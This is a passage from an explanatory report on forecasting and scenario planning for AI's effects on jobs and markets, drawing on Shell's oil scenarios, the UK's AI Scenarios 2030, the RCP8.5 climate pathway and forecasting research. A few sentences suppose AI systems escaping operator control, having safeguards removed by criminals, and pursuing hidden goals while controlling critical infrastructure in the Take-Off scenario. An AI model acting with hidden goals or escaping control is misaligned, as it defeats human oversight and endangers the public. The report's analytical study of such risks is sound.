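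The memo opens with "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction" and states at the end that some of it is certain not to happen. It gives the scenario no probability. On Monday 23 February, the day after the memo appeared, the S&P 500 fell by about 1%, and American Express and DoorDash, which both feature in the memo, fell by much more.

The Supreme Court had also struck down many of President Trump's tariffs on the Friday, and over the weekend he had announced a new global tariff of 15%. On the Monday, IBM's shares fell by 13% after Anthropic said its AI could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that brings IBM a lot of business. Software shares had already been falling for weeks because of AI. The larger falls among companies that Citrini had named suggest the memo had some effect, but nobody can say how much of the day's loss it caused.

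Even if the memo caused the index's entire fall, investors need not have believed its story. Suppose they had given a 38% crash a 2% chance and, after reading the memo, raised that to 5%. The expected loss would rise by 3% of 38%, or about 1.1%, which is roughly what the index lost. A small rise in the probability investors give a disaster can move the market even if they still think the disaster very unlikely. Headlines that blamed the memo for the fall made it look as though investors had accepted its conclusion.

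Better AI is only the first step in the scenario. Firms must also adopt it within about two years and cut staff instead of producing more. The workers they lay off must fail to find comparable jobs, and lenders must have too little capital to absorb their losses. Total spending must also fall, and lower wages alone don't guarantee that. Suppose firms save $100 billion in wages. If workers would have spent $90 billion of that and the firms' owners spend only $40 billion of it, consumer spending falls by $50 billion. But if firms invest another $50 billion in data centres, or the government taxes the profits and gives the money to people who will spend it, total spending need not fall.

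Within days, Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, disputed these links in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that surveys showed no surge in daily use of AI at work. He argued that new technologies spread slowly at first, and that rapid automation would push up the price of computing power until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. He also argued that higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves people with more to spend.

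Flight's reply makes a strong case about the missing links, but it is weaker evidence about 2028. Job advertisements in early 2026 show that the collapse had not started, but Citrini had said the same. The cost of computing power protects workers only while it stays high relative to wages, and the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling quickly. Flight showed that the memo's outcome needs several unusual conditions at once, but he could not show that they will never occur together.

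### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate researchers lost track of what a scenario meant over a much longer period. The scenario, RCP8.5, is one of four pathways they adopted so that climate models around the world could use the same inputs. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Riahi and colleagues (2011), who developed it, assumed a large population, slow growth in incomes, modest technical progress and no climate policy. Its emissions were the highest of the four and near the top of the range even among published scenarios without climate policy.

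In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that scientists, policymakers and journalists had come to treat the emissions pathway RCP8.5 as the likely result of carrying on as before. RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century and led to almost 5°C of warming. Hausfather and Peters estimated that existing policies would likely lead to around 3°C.

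The meaning of RCP8.5 changed in small steps. It was a high case among futures without climate policy, but people began to treat it as *the* future without climate policy, partly because studies of the benefits of cutting emissions need a baseline, and RCP8.5 gave the clearest contrast. "No climate policy" then became "business as usual", a phrase Riahi and colleagues had used, which most people take to mean what will happen if nothing changes. That reading left out the other no-policy futures and the condition that there be no climate policy, even though many countries already had such policies.

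Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of it, and argued that it was also the best match for stated policies up to 2050. The match to 2020 is weak evidence about 2100, because the four pathways had barely separated by then. The next closest was RCP2.6, the pathway with the lowest emissions, which was off by 7.4%. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match up to 2050 depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below RCP8.5.

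A better defence of RCP8.5 is that a high case is useful even if it is unlikely. Warming could release more carbon from soils and thawing ground than models expect, so moderate emissions might still lead to severe warming. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 as low, but it did not rule out that these feedbacks could raise carbon dioxide to similar concentrations. An engineer therefore has good reason to test a sea wall design against RCP8.5, even though the scenario is a poor estimate of how high the sea will be.

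### Forecasts that change what they predict

People act on forecasts, and their actions can make a forecast come true or fail. This is called *reflexivity*. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard example in 1948. A sound bank can fail because its customers hear that it will fail and all withdraw their money at once. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Technological trends can work similarly. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who said that Moore's Law became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company knew it would fall behind unless it kept up. From 1994 the American chip industry used the law as the baseline for its shared plans. Forecasts of rapid AI progress may likewise attract the money and researchers that produce it, and pessimistic forecasts may drive them away. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI laboratories share social circles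 and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes and reinforce one another. This effect has limits, since belief cannot make a fundamentally unsound method work.

Other forecasts defeat themselves. Suppose a forecaster calculates that a wave of office layoffs has a 40% chance if nobody reacts to her forecast. The government does react, and its measures cut the chance by half of whatever figure she publishes. If she publishes 40%, the true chance becomes 20%. If she publishes 20%, the government does less and the true chance becomes 30%. Only one figure, *p*, is still correct after she has published it:

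p = 40% − 0.5p, so p ≈ 27%

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast of this kind can exist, provided the forecaster knows how people will respond. Nobody knows how governments will respond to forecasts about AI. In Merton's bank example, there are also two correct forecasts, because the bank will survive or fail depending on which everyone expects, and nobody can tell which will happen by studying its accounts.

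Forecasts can change what happens, which makes old forecasts harder to judge. The high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 looks less likely now partly because governments adopted climate policies and supported cheaper solar power, and warnings about high emissions were one reason they did so. AI 2027 aimed to start a debate about how to "steer toward positive futures", and Vice President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. If such warnings lead governments to slow AI down, superintelligence may arrive later than the scenario forecast. Critics could then count the delay as a failed prediction, even though the scenario would have achieved part of its purpose.

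## How does scenario planning keep several outcomes open, and does it work?

In *scenario planning*, an organisation writes several contrasting scenarios and asks how its plans would fare in each. Someone who reads only one scenario can easily take it for a forecast. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that government agencies in the United States and France began using the method in the 1950s, and that by 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used it. Much of its reputation comes from the oil company Shell, whose planners described an oil crisis before the one that began in October 1973.

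### Shell's oil scenarios

Pierre Wack, an economist, directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios* (1985), he argues that planners should separate what is already certain from what is not. A *predetermined element* is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet appeared. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Someone who knows about the rain can predict high water at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. A *critical uncertainty* is an important factor whose course nobody knows. In the Ganges example, this might be whether Benares will evacuate the riverbank in time.

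Shell built its first scenarios only from uncertainties. In 1970, planners at its French company combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open its oil market, into four futures. In 1971, the planners wrote four more scenarios for the whole group. One continued existing trends. In the other three, oil-producing governments tripled their taxes, the world economy grew slowly, or coal and nuclear power took market share from oil. Senior managers found these scenarios reasonable but could not base any decision on them.

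Wack's team then studied the oil-producing countries one at a time. Within about five years, Iran would be pumping oil faster than companies could find more, so it would do better to raise prices than to expand production. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. No country had both ample reserves and a use for all the income from them. Meanwhile, American oil production had peaked and Japan's demand was growing by about 20% a year. Wack began to see higher oil prices as inevitable, like the flood at Benares after heavy rain upstream.

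In 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, oil supplies ran short around 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate prices. In its three versions, private companies dealt with the shortage, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it. In the second family, enough oil somehow remained available. Wack included this family to show managers how much they would have to believe to carry on as before.

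One of these scenarios needed what the team called three miracles. Companies had to find huge reserves in every oil region, producing countries had to pump as much as their customers wanted, and supplies had to escape any interruption from war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity to replace lost oil. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough oil. If the regions' results were independent, the chance that three particular regions would all yield enough was 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

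By 1973 the planners had dropped the second family and treated a large price rise as certain. They left open when it would come, how high prices would go, and whether governments would respond with controls or leave prices to the market. They also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the rise came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

The planners deserve credit for predicting the direction of prices and explaining it, although the crisis came about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios. Their effect on what Shell did is much less clear. Wack admits that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. The next set worked better, but he says the events of October 1973 convinced any managers who still had doubts. Harvard Business Review (2013) says Shell's planners had foreseen the decade's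 crises "to some extent", and that prediction was never really the aim.

Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* reports that Shell rose from seventh to second place among the big oil companies, but adds that scholars dispute whether scenarios were the cause. One company's rise can't settle that, because Shell also differed from its rivals in its oil fields, refineries and managers. Other companies should have had similar success if scenarios reliably improved decisions, but strategy+business reports that most struggle to turn their scenarios into decisions.

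Shell's 1971 scenarios kept every outcome open, and managers couldn't use them. The later scenarios were more useful because Wack's team had settled one question, the direction of oil prices, by working out what each producer wanted. The team then wrote scenarios about the questions it couldn't settle.

### Britain's AI scenarios

It is harder to decide what is predetermined about AI. Barnett and colleagues would include full automation, whereas *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK Government Office for Science wrote to help officials plan policy, leaves even the pace of AI progress open. The Office published it in June 2026 to replace its 2023 scenarios because AI and world politics had changed so much.

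For the 2023 set, the authors chose five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get on. They gave each one two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations that were implausible or contradicted themselves, leaving 13. Finally, experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely.

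Scenario planners have to discard most combinations of uncertainties, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, describes a study in which 14 uncertainties produced more than 15 million combinations. The people who choose which combinations to keep therefore have a large influence on which futures everyone else considers.

In 2026 the authors separated job losses from adoption, because a technology can spread widely without replacing the people who use it. They scored each of the resulting six uncertainties from 1 to 5:

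| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete to build the best AI and that access to it is cheap. A high score for security means that AI does what its operators intend and that misuse is limited. A score of 1 does not mean zero, since even in Slow Burn, AI in 2030 is widely used and substantially more capable than it was in mid-2026. Small differences between scores mean little, and Slow Burn's score for access is 3 in the main text but 2 in an annex.

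### The same AI in different economies

AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. In Slow Burn, worries about reliability, legal liability and public opposition limit what organisations let AI do. The economy gains little, and job losses are mostly in junior and routine work. Criminals use AI for cyberattacks, but defenders generally keep up because AI also helps them find and fix weaknesses.

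In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones. Businesses adapt these models cheaply and give them more freedom to act. This brings considerable growth, but also layoffs in technology, finance and professional services. Criminals can download the same models and remove the safeguards. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of an AI system altogether.

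The authors describe the AI in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy in almost the same words. In both, it can do most of the tasks of a person who works remotely, including projects that would take an experienced worker a month or more. The British economy looks very different:

| | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | Several American companies | Two American companies |
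| What most firms do with AI | Produce more | Replace office staff |
| Unemployment | Stable | As high as in a recession |
| Economic growth | A boom | Weak, because people spend less and profits go abroad |

In Augmented Growth, a shortage of computing power, along with law and custom, keeps people involved in most tasks. AI makes workers more productive, their pay rises, and their spending creates jobs in hospitality and construction. In Transformation Economy, AI costs much less than an employee, and firms automate quickly from 2029. Only half the people they replace find other work.

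The authors designed the scenarios to contrast, so the comparison can't show that either outcome is likely. It does show that a forecaster would need to know more than how capable AI will be, including whether it will cost less than an employee and whether there will be enough computing power to run it everywhere. More capable AI doesn't always mean more job losses in these scenarios. Open Frontier scores higher for job displacement than Augmented Growth, although its AI is much weaker.

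### Testing a retraining grant

The Government Office for Science advises officials to test a plan against every scenario, note where it fails, and look for changes that would help in more than one. Suppose the government plans to give any office worker who loses a job because of AI £6,000 for a year-long course to train for another office job. The grant is invented, but the conditions it would face come from the five scenarios.

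| | What happens to the grant | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Few people qualify, partly because some firms stop hiring juniors instead of dismissing anyone | Admit people looking for a first job |
| Open Frontier | Most displaced workers find new jobs anyway, but often on much lower pay | Judge courses by what students earn afterwards |
| Augmented Growth | The grant works well, but many people need new skills for the jobs they already have | Let people train before they lose a job |
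| Transformation Economy | Claims surge in 2029, and most new jobs involve manual work or personal contact | Pay for courses in fields such as care and construction, and prepare income support |
| Take-Off | Claims surge, and robots can also do complex physical work in many industries | Keep courses short and rely mainly on income support |

A minister who tested the grant only against the Augmented Growth scenario would have changed very little about it. Across all five scenarios, the grant's most serious fault is that it requires people to train for another office job, since those jobs disappear in the two scenarios with the most displacement. Limiting the grant to people who have lost a job is also a mistake in several scenarios, because it excludes young people who can't get a first job.

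The cost of the grant would also vary, from £300 million with 50,000 claimants to £12 billion with 2 million. Training can't create jobs by itself. If a million people compete for 500,000 vacancies, half of them will remain out of work however good their courses were.

A better design would offer short courses in many occupations to people seeking a first job, people in work and people who have lost a job. The government could also pass a law in advance that switches money to income support if, say, fewer than half of trainees find work within six months. That rule would cost little in the three milder scenarios and save months of argument in the other two. No version of the grant would help with the main danger in Take-Off, where an AI system with hidden goals controls critical infrastructure.

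### Futures the scenarios leave out

The five scenarios do not include a future in which AI is highly capable but people are slow to use it. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Government Office for Science explains that more reliable AI has more uses and earns more trust. It also acknowledges that laws, habits and limited access could still hold adoption back, which would also mean fewer job losses.

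This is a serious gap, because many of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey seem to expect something like the missing future. The history of radiology and factory electrification also suggests a future like this. In that future, the main risk for the retraining grant is that the government spends the money years before many people need it.

The scenarios also leave out any response from the UK government. This is reasonable because officials can't measure what a policy would add if the scenario already includes it. But it produces futures in which unemployment reaches recession levels and ministers do nothing, which is improbable. Readers could forget this assumption, as they did the one behind the climate scenario RCP8.5.

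*A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Unum, a British insurer that sells sick pay and other benefits through employers. Unum's planners chose two main uncertainties: whether AI would mostly destroy or create jobs, and how far the government would intervene. Ministers can choose how far to intervene, but Unum can't, so it has to prepare for several possibilities.

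Ramírez and colleagues also have a useful way to find outcomes that an organisation has ruled out without noticing. They identify its *ghost scenario*, the future that its current strategy takes for granted. Unum's planners found theirs by surveying and interviewing executives, who mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. The planners then wrote three scenarios that contradicted this view.

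Users of a scenario set can narrow it further. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the AI scenarios, it dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier and assumed AI would be highly capable. Its planners reasoned that the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. The three remaining scenarios strain a plan most, so they are good for finding its weaknesses. But a hospital that trains fewer doctors because it expects excellent AI would fare worst in one of the two scenarios the department dropped.

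### Likelihoods in the findings

The British scenarios deliberately omit estimates of how likely each one is, on the grounds that some uncertainty is too deep for more data or calculation to resolve. Yet one of the key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030", although many companies and countries compete in that market in Open Frontier, one of the five scenarios.

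They say that these findings are themes that recur in most of the scenarios, not predictions. Experts chose the original five for their variety, so a theme's appearance in four of them doesn't mean it has an 80% chance of coming true. If the authors have separate evidence that the market will stay concentrated, they think Open Frontier is less likely in that respect, and officials would benefit from knowing how much less. The finding that AI will become more capable doesn't have this problem, because it holds in all five scenarios and strong evidence supports it.

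The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its AI scenarios by reducing 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, then grouping and filtering those combinations. *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, with two endings each. The Centre decided not to give likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility in its own right. But one of its main conclusions is still a claim about likelihood: "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely."

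The two groups left different questions open. The Centre did not make job losses one of its nine questions because it thought they would largely depend on how well AI can work without supervision. The British group treated job losses as a separate uncertainty, so it could write two scenarios with the same AI and opposite effects on employment. The Centre, however, treated government action as uncertain, and one of its questions was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, would agree to restrict the most powerful AI. An official who used both sets of scenarios would see more possible futures than either set shows alone.

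The Centre also left out some futures that it considered plausible, such as one in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought policymakers had more to learn from a scenario with misuse. So a future's absence from a set of scenarios does not mean it is unlikely.

### Experiments on scenario planning

Few researchers have tested whether scenario planning improves judgement. Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments, all with students, and two contradicted each other. In 1993 Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which means they had become less sure of their estimates. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students to forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who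 had read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who had not.

The two groups of students had different tasks, and only the second experiment had a control group, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Schoemaker suggests the method uses one bias to counter another. The conjunction fallacy can make an unusual future seem more likely, which offsets people's overconfidence in what they already expect. If he is right, scenarios could improve a person's overall view of the future while making some individual stories seem too likely.

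The third experiment, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), involved 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves.

Phadnis and colleagues tested the method on experienced people with real decisions to make. They ran day-long workshops at three American transport agencies, where executives, government planners and other experts judged investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each group worked through one scenario in the morning, and in the afternoon everyone discussed the results from all of them.

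The morning sessions showed how strongly a single scenario can sway people's judgement. At a seaport, experts changed their view of an investment, or their confidence in that view, in 71% of cases. Overall, 47% of these changes were in the investment's favour and 53% went against it. The share in favour was 63% where the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and the share against was 69% where the group had found it wasteful. People who were certain at the start changed their minds about half as often as the rest. Someone who works through only one AI scenario may likewise come to prefer whatever policy suits it.

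Seeing several scenarios made the port's experts neither more nor less confident on average. They put their average confidence at 81% both before the workshop and after it, although they had changed 69% of their individual judgements. At a federal agency, however, 27 experts became more willing to keep their options open. They chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure:

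| Choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Set money aside for that kind of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is useful evidence, because people who are unsure about the future should usually give up something for flexibility. But the workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. A day of discussion with other experts might have had the same effect without any scenarios. Participants also read in the questionnaire which options were more flexible, so they may have guessed the answer the researchers hoped for.

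*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) compared people who were shown the future as scenarios with people who were shown it as a forecast. Both groups used a computer tool to choose among many strategies, and they explored the options in much the same way. The scenario group more often chose strategies that worked reasonably well across the whole range of futures, apparently because its members paid more attention to the worst cases. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, people played a business game in which a successful strategy stopped working. Players who had imagined different futures were better at switching to a new strategy, though the benefit depended on how well they had been doing before.

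These results suggest that scenario planning can make people more flexible and better prepared for bad outcomes. They do not show that it improves forecasting, and Tetlock's exercises suggest that it can make forecasts worse. Scenario planning can therefore help a planner choose a policy and still distort their view of what is likely.

Nobody has shown that scenario planning makes organisations more successful in the long run. Phadnis and colleagues mention a study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and earned higher profits, but stronger companies may be more likely to pay for scenario planning. Phadnis and colleagues' own workshops lasted a day, while Shell has used scenarios continuously for decades, so its effects at Shell could be larger.

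### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Ramírez and colleagues say that a useful scenario is "plausible, not probable". They recommend scenarios when they think nobody can judge what is probable. AI may be such a case, since experts disagree widely about it and their forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Attaching probabilities to scenarios may also lead officials to ignore one with a 5% chance, even though a 5% chance of mass unemployment deserves some preparation.

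Convergence Analysis thinks planners have to judge which scenarios are likelier. They could skip this for a plan that works in every scenario, but most plans work in some and fail in others. Suppose the government could prepare a system of income support for £1 billion. Having it ready would save £5 billion if mass job losses came and nothing if they didn't. Preparing pays off on average if the chance of mass job losses is above 20%, because 20% of £5 billion is £1 billion. Ministers therefore only need to judge whether the chance is above or below 20%.

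Planners can also compare regrets, as Wack did with his phantom scenarios. If the government prepares and the job losses never come, it has wasted £1 billion. If it doesn't prepare and they do come, it is £4 billion worse off than it could have been. Someone who wants to avoid the larger regret will prepare, without estimating any probability. But this rule leads to the same choice whether mass job losses have a 40% chance or a 0.1% chance, and at 0.1% the government would be spending £1 billion to save an average of £5 million. The choice also depends on which scenarios the planners wrote, because a bad enough one can justify almost any precaution.

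Planners who reject probabilities still use rough ones. Wack considered an oil shortage the most likely outcome in 1972 and dismissed the three-miracles scenario because it was very unlikely. Anyone who rejects a combination as implausible is also judging its probability too low to matter. If planners don't give probabilities, readers will supply their own. Unemployment reaches recession levels in two of the five British scenarios, so an official might assume the chance of this is about 40%, although nobody chose the scenarios to be equally likely.

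The only real obstacle to assigning probabilities to those five scenarios is that the authors expect the future to mix elements of several, so it makes little sense to ask for the chance that Slow Burn "happens". But experts could say how likely each scenario is to be the best match in 2030, as they did in Karger and colleagues' survey. Only one scenario can be the best match, so the probabilities would have to add up to 100%.

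Probabilities are most useful for questions whose answers would change a decision. For the retraining grant, two such questions are whether most displaced office workers will find other jobs and whether those jobs will be in offices. Officials could use the scenarios to identify these questions, then ask forecasters who did not take part in the exercise to estimate the probabilities. Given Tetlock's results, people who have just spent a day imagining all five futures are likely to find too many of them convincing.

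## How can a forecast be worded and updated without claiming too much?

Nobody could check the forecast "AI will end office work and leave a few companies in charge". It has no date, and people would disagree about what counts as office work or as being in charge. It also combines several claims that could come true separately. The table lists these claims separately, with invented probabilities for the factual ones.

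| | Rewritten claim | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | By the end of 2030, an AI system on sale can finish 80% of a fixed set of week-long office assignments well enough for clients to accept the work | No government stops companies from training stronger models | 80% |
| Deployment | By the end of 2032, most large American firms let AI finish such assignments without a person checking each one | The capability claim is true | 50% |
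| Employment | In 2035, the United States has less than half as many office and administrative support jobs as in 2025 | The deployment claim is true | 20% |
| Market structure | In 2035, three companies receive more than 75% of world spending on AI models | The deployment claim is true | 40% |
| Desirability | The change is bad for society | | None |

The employment claim is worded in terms of jobs because "the share of office work that AI has automated" is hard to measure. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* gives the example of a restaurant that designs a new menu to suit machines instead of automating its old kitchen, so nobody could say what share of the old work it had automated. Job counts are an imperfect measure too, since a recession can also reduce them.

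The market claim refers to any three companies, because a list of today's leaders would miss a newcomer. It covers only money, so someone who thinks AI companies will be "in charge" of governments needs another claim, perhaps about which laws will pass.

Suppose the job losses have a 2% chance if the deployment claim is false, and that firms can't deploy AI in this way unless the capability claim is true. The deployment claim then has a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5), and the overall chance of the job losses is:

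0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.092

The confident original forecast has become a 9% chance of an outcome much milder than the end of office work. Someone who believes the original would choose higher figures, but would have to defend each one.

The last row has no probability because no observation in 2035 could settle it. A forecaster could estimate the chance that people will be poorer or less satisfied with their lives, and later use surveys to check the outcome. People would still have to decide how much each of those things matters. Some philosophers assign degrees of confidence to moral views, but nobody can score that confidence against events.

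### Words for probabilities

Many forecasters avoid numbers and write that something is "likely" or "a real possibility", but such phrases can hide large disagreements about the odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalls that he and his colleagues reported in March 1951 that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Kent had in mind a 65% chance, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

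Kent and a colleague proposed fixed meanings:

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would ignore the definitions, which Kent admitted. Hickman describes a survey of 23 NATO analysts in which "probable" could mean 30% to one and 80% to another.

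Numbers avoid this problem and can preserve information that the words lose. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them into categories like Kent's made them less accurate. Most of those forecasts concerned near-term events, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 9% chance from an 11% chance for 2035. But 9% is clearer than "almost certainly not", the phrase it would get in Kent's table.

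### Finding questions worth asking

Forecasts for 2035 or 2100 take too long to check, so forecasters need earlier questions whose answers would change those forecasts. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of such questions, with the probability of the distant outcome along each branch. In *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study at the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a way to build these trees. Their distant question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

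A research team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the risk, then suggested an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would greatly change the estimate. The interviewer then asked for events at later dates. The team turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute answering each one. The team chose questions for closer study based on these answers and on rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views.

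To measure how informative a question is, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty its answer would remove on average. For an outcome with probability *p*, they measured uncertainty by its entropy, which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is 50%:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

If someone gives an outcome a 10% chance, the entropy of that estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is 0.469 bits. Say an earlier event has a 50% chance of happening, and would change the estimate to 15% if it happened and 5% if it didn't. Those estimates have entropies of 0.610 and 0.286, which average 0.448, so learning whether the event happened would remove an average of 0.021 bits, or about 4.5% of the uncertainty. An event that would raise the estimate to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would remove about 2.4% on average. A forecasting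 question is more useful when its answer could change the estimate substantially and both answers are reasonably likely.

McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with popular ones from forecasting websites. These are some of the superforecasters' average scores:

| Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | 6.3% |
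| Does AI shut many people out of voting, travel, housing or their own money by 2030? | 3.6% |
| Does OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence? (website) | 0.3% |
| A question about language models and chess (website) | 0.0% |

For questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website ones. Their advantage was even larger for questions that would resolve later, but with so few forecasters that could have been chance. One person's strong opinion could also raise a question's average considerably. The website questions were at a disadvantage because they were not written to shed light on extinction. The scores also measure only how much people expect to change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions resolve.

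Still, the chess result shows that a question can track AI's abilities closely yet give forecasters almost no information about the outcome they care about. Even the best question reduced their uncertainty by only about 6%.

People with different starting views also need different questions. The superforecasters gave extinction an average chance of 0.25%, and the experts who rated the questions gave it 17%. The most informative question for the experts was whether anyone would have built a safe AGI by 2070. It removed nearly 15% of their uncertainty but only 0.4% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

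### Joining scenarios to forecasts

In *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic, 2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock propose combining scenarios with short-term forecasts. Scenarios can cover decades but leave planners with too many futures to prepare for. Forecasters can give useful probabilities, but their accuracy falls towards chance after three to five years. So Scoblic and Tetlock suggest writing several varied short-term questions for each scenario and watching whether the forecasts move together, to tell which scenario is arriving.

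Their example is a RAND study with four scenarios for China in 2050. For the one in which China dominates the world, they suggest asking whether China will control the disputed island of Itu Aba by the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state broadcaster will have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant.

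Planners can learn from a cluster of forecasts before any of the events happen. If good forecasters raised their estimate of the chance that China takes Taiwan from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know. But planners shouldn't revise their view of 2050 unless the other forecasts in the cluster moved the same way.

The broadcasting question shows why a cluster needs varied questions. In March 2025 the US government put most of Voice of America's staff on leave. If the Chinese broadcaster overtakes it, the cause may be a decision in Washington rather than China's success. The other questions don't have that flaw. China did not take Itu Aba in 2020, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023, so neither answer supported that scenario.

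RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* also recommends question clusters. Scoblic and Tetlock argue for them but report no trial, so their argument doesn't show that clusters improve decisions. A cluster about AI would need questions about more than capability, because two of the British government's scenarios contain almost the same AI but very different labour markets. A forecaster could tell those two apart only by asking about matters such as hiring, wages and the price of AI.

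### Which signposts has AI reached?

A *signpost* is an observable event, named in advance, that should change one's view of which future is coming. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. They think either would be a reason to revise scenarios in which advanced AI is still far off.

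By late 2026, leading models could often do a day or more of software work. That is well short of several weeks, so AI has not clearly reached the first signpost.

Whether AI has automated half of AI research depends on what counts as research. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, so it has passed 50% if code is the measure. But Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that people still directed research strategy and came up with the new hypotheses. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't settle the question, because the speed would double if AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, or if AI helped people do everything twice as fast without fully automating any of it.

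Signposts can also go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues' table of indicators lists AI as "well below expert level" on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning problems. Elsewhere in the report, they say a Google model scored about 85% on it in February 2026. Anyone who keeps such a list should record when they last checked each entry.

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating signposts as "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances. But officials can easily ignore a signpost if they haven't committed to any response. They could promise a public review within, say, 60 days of reaching it, which would force them to reconsider the policy without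 deciding the outcome beforehand.

### What one signpost should change

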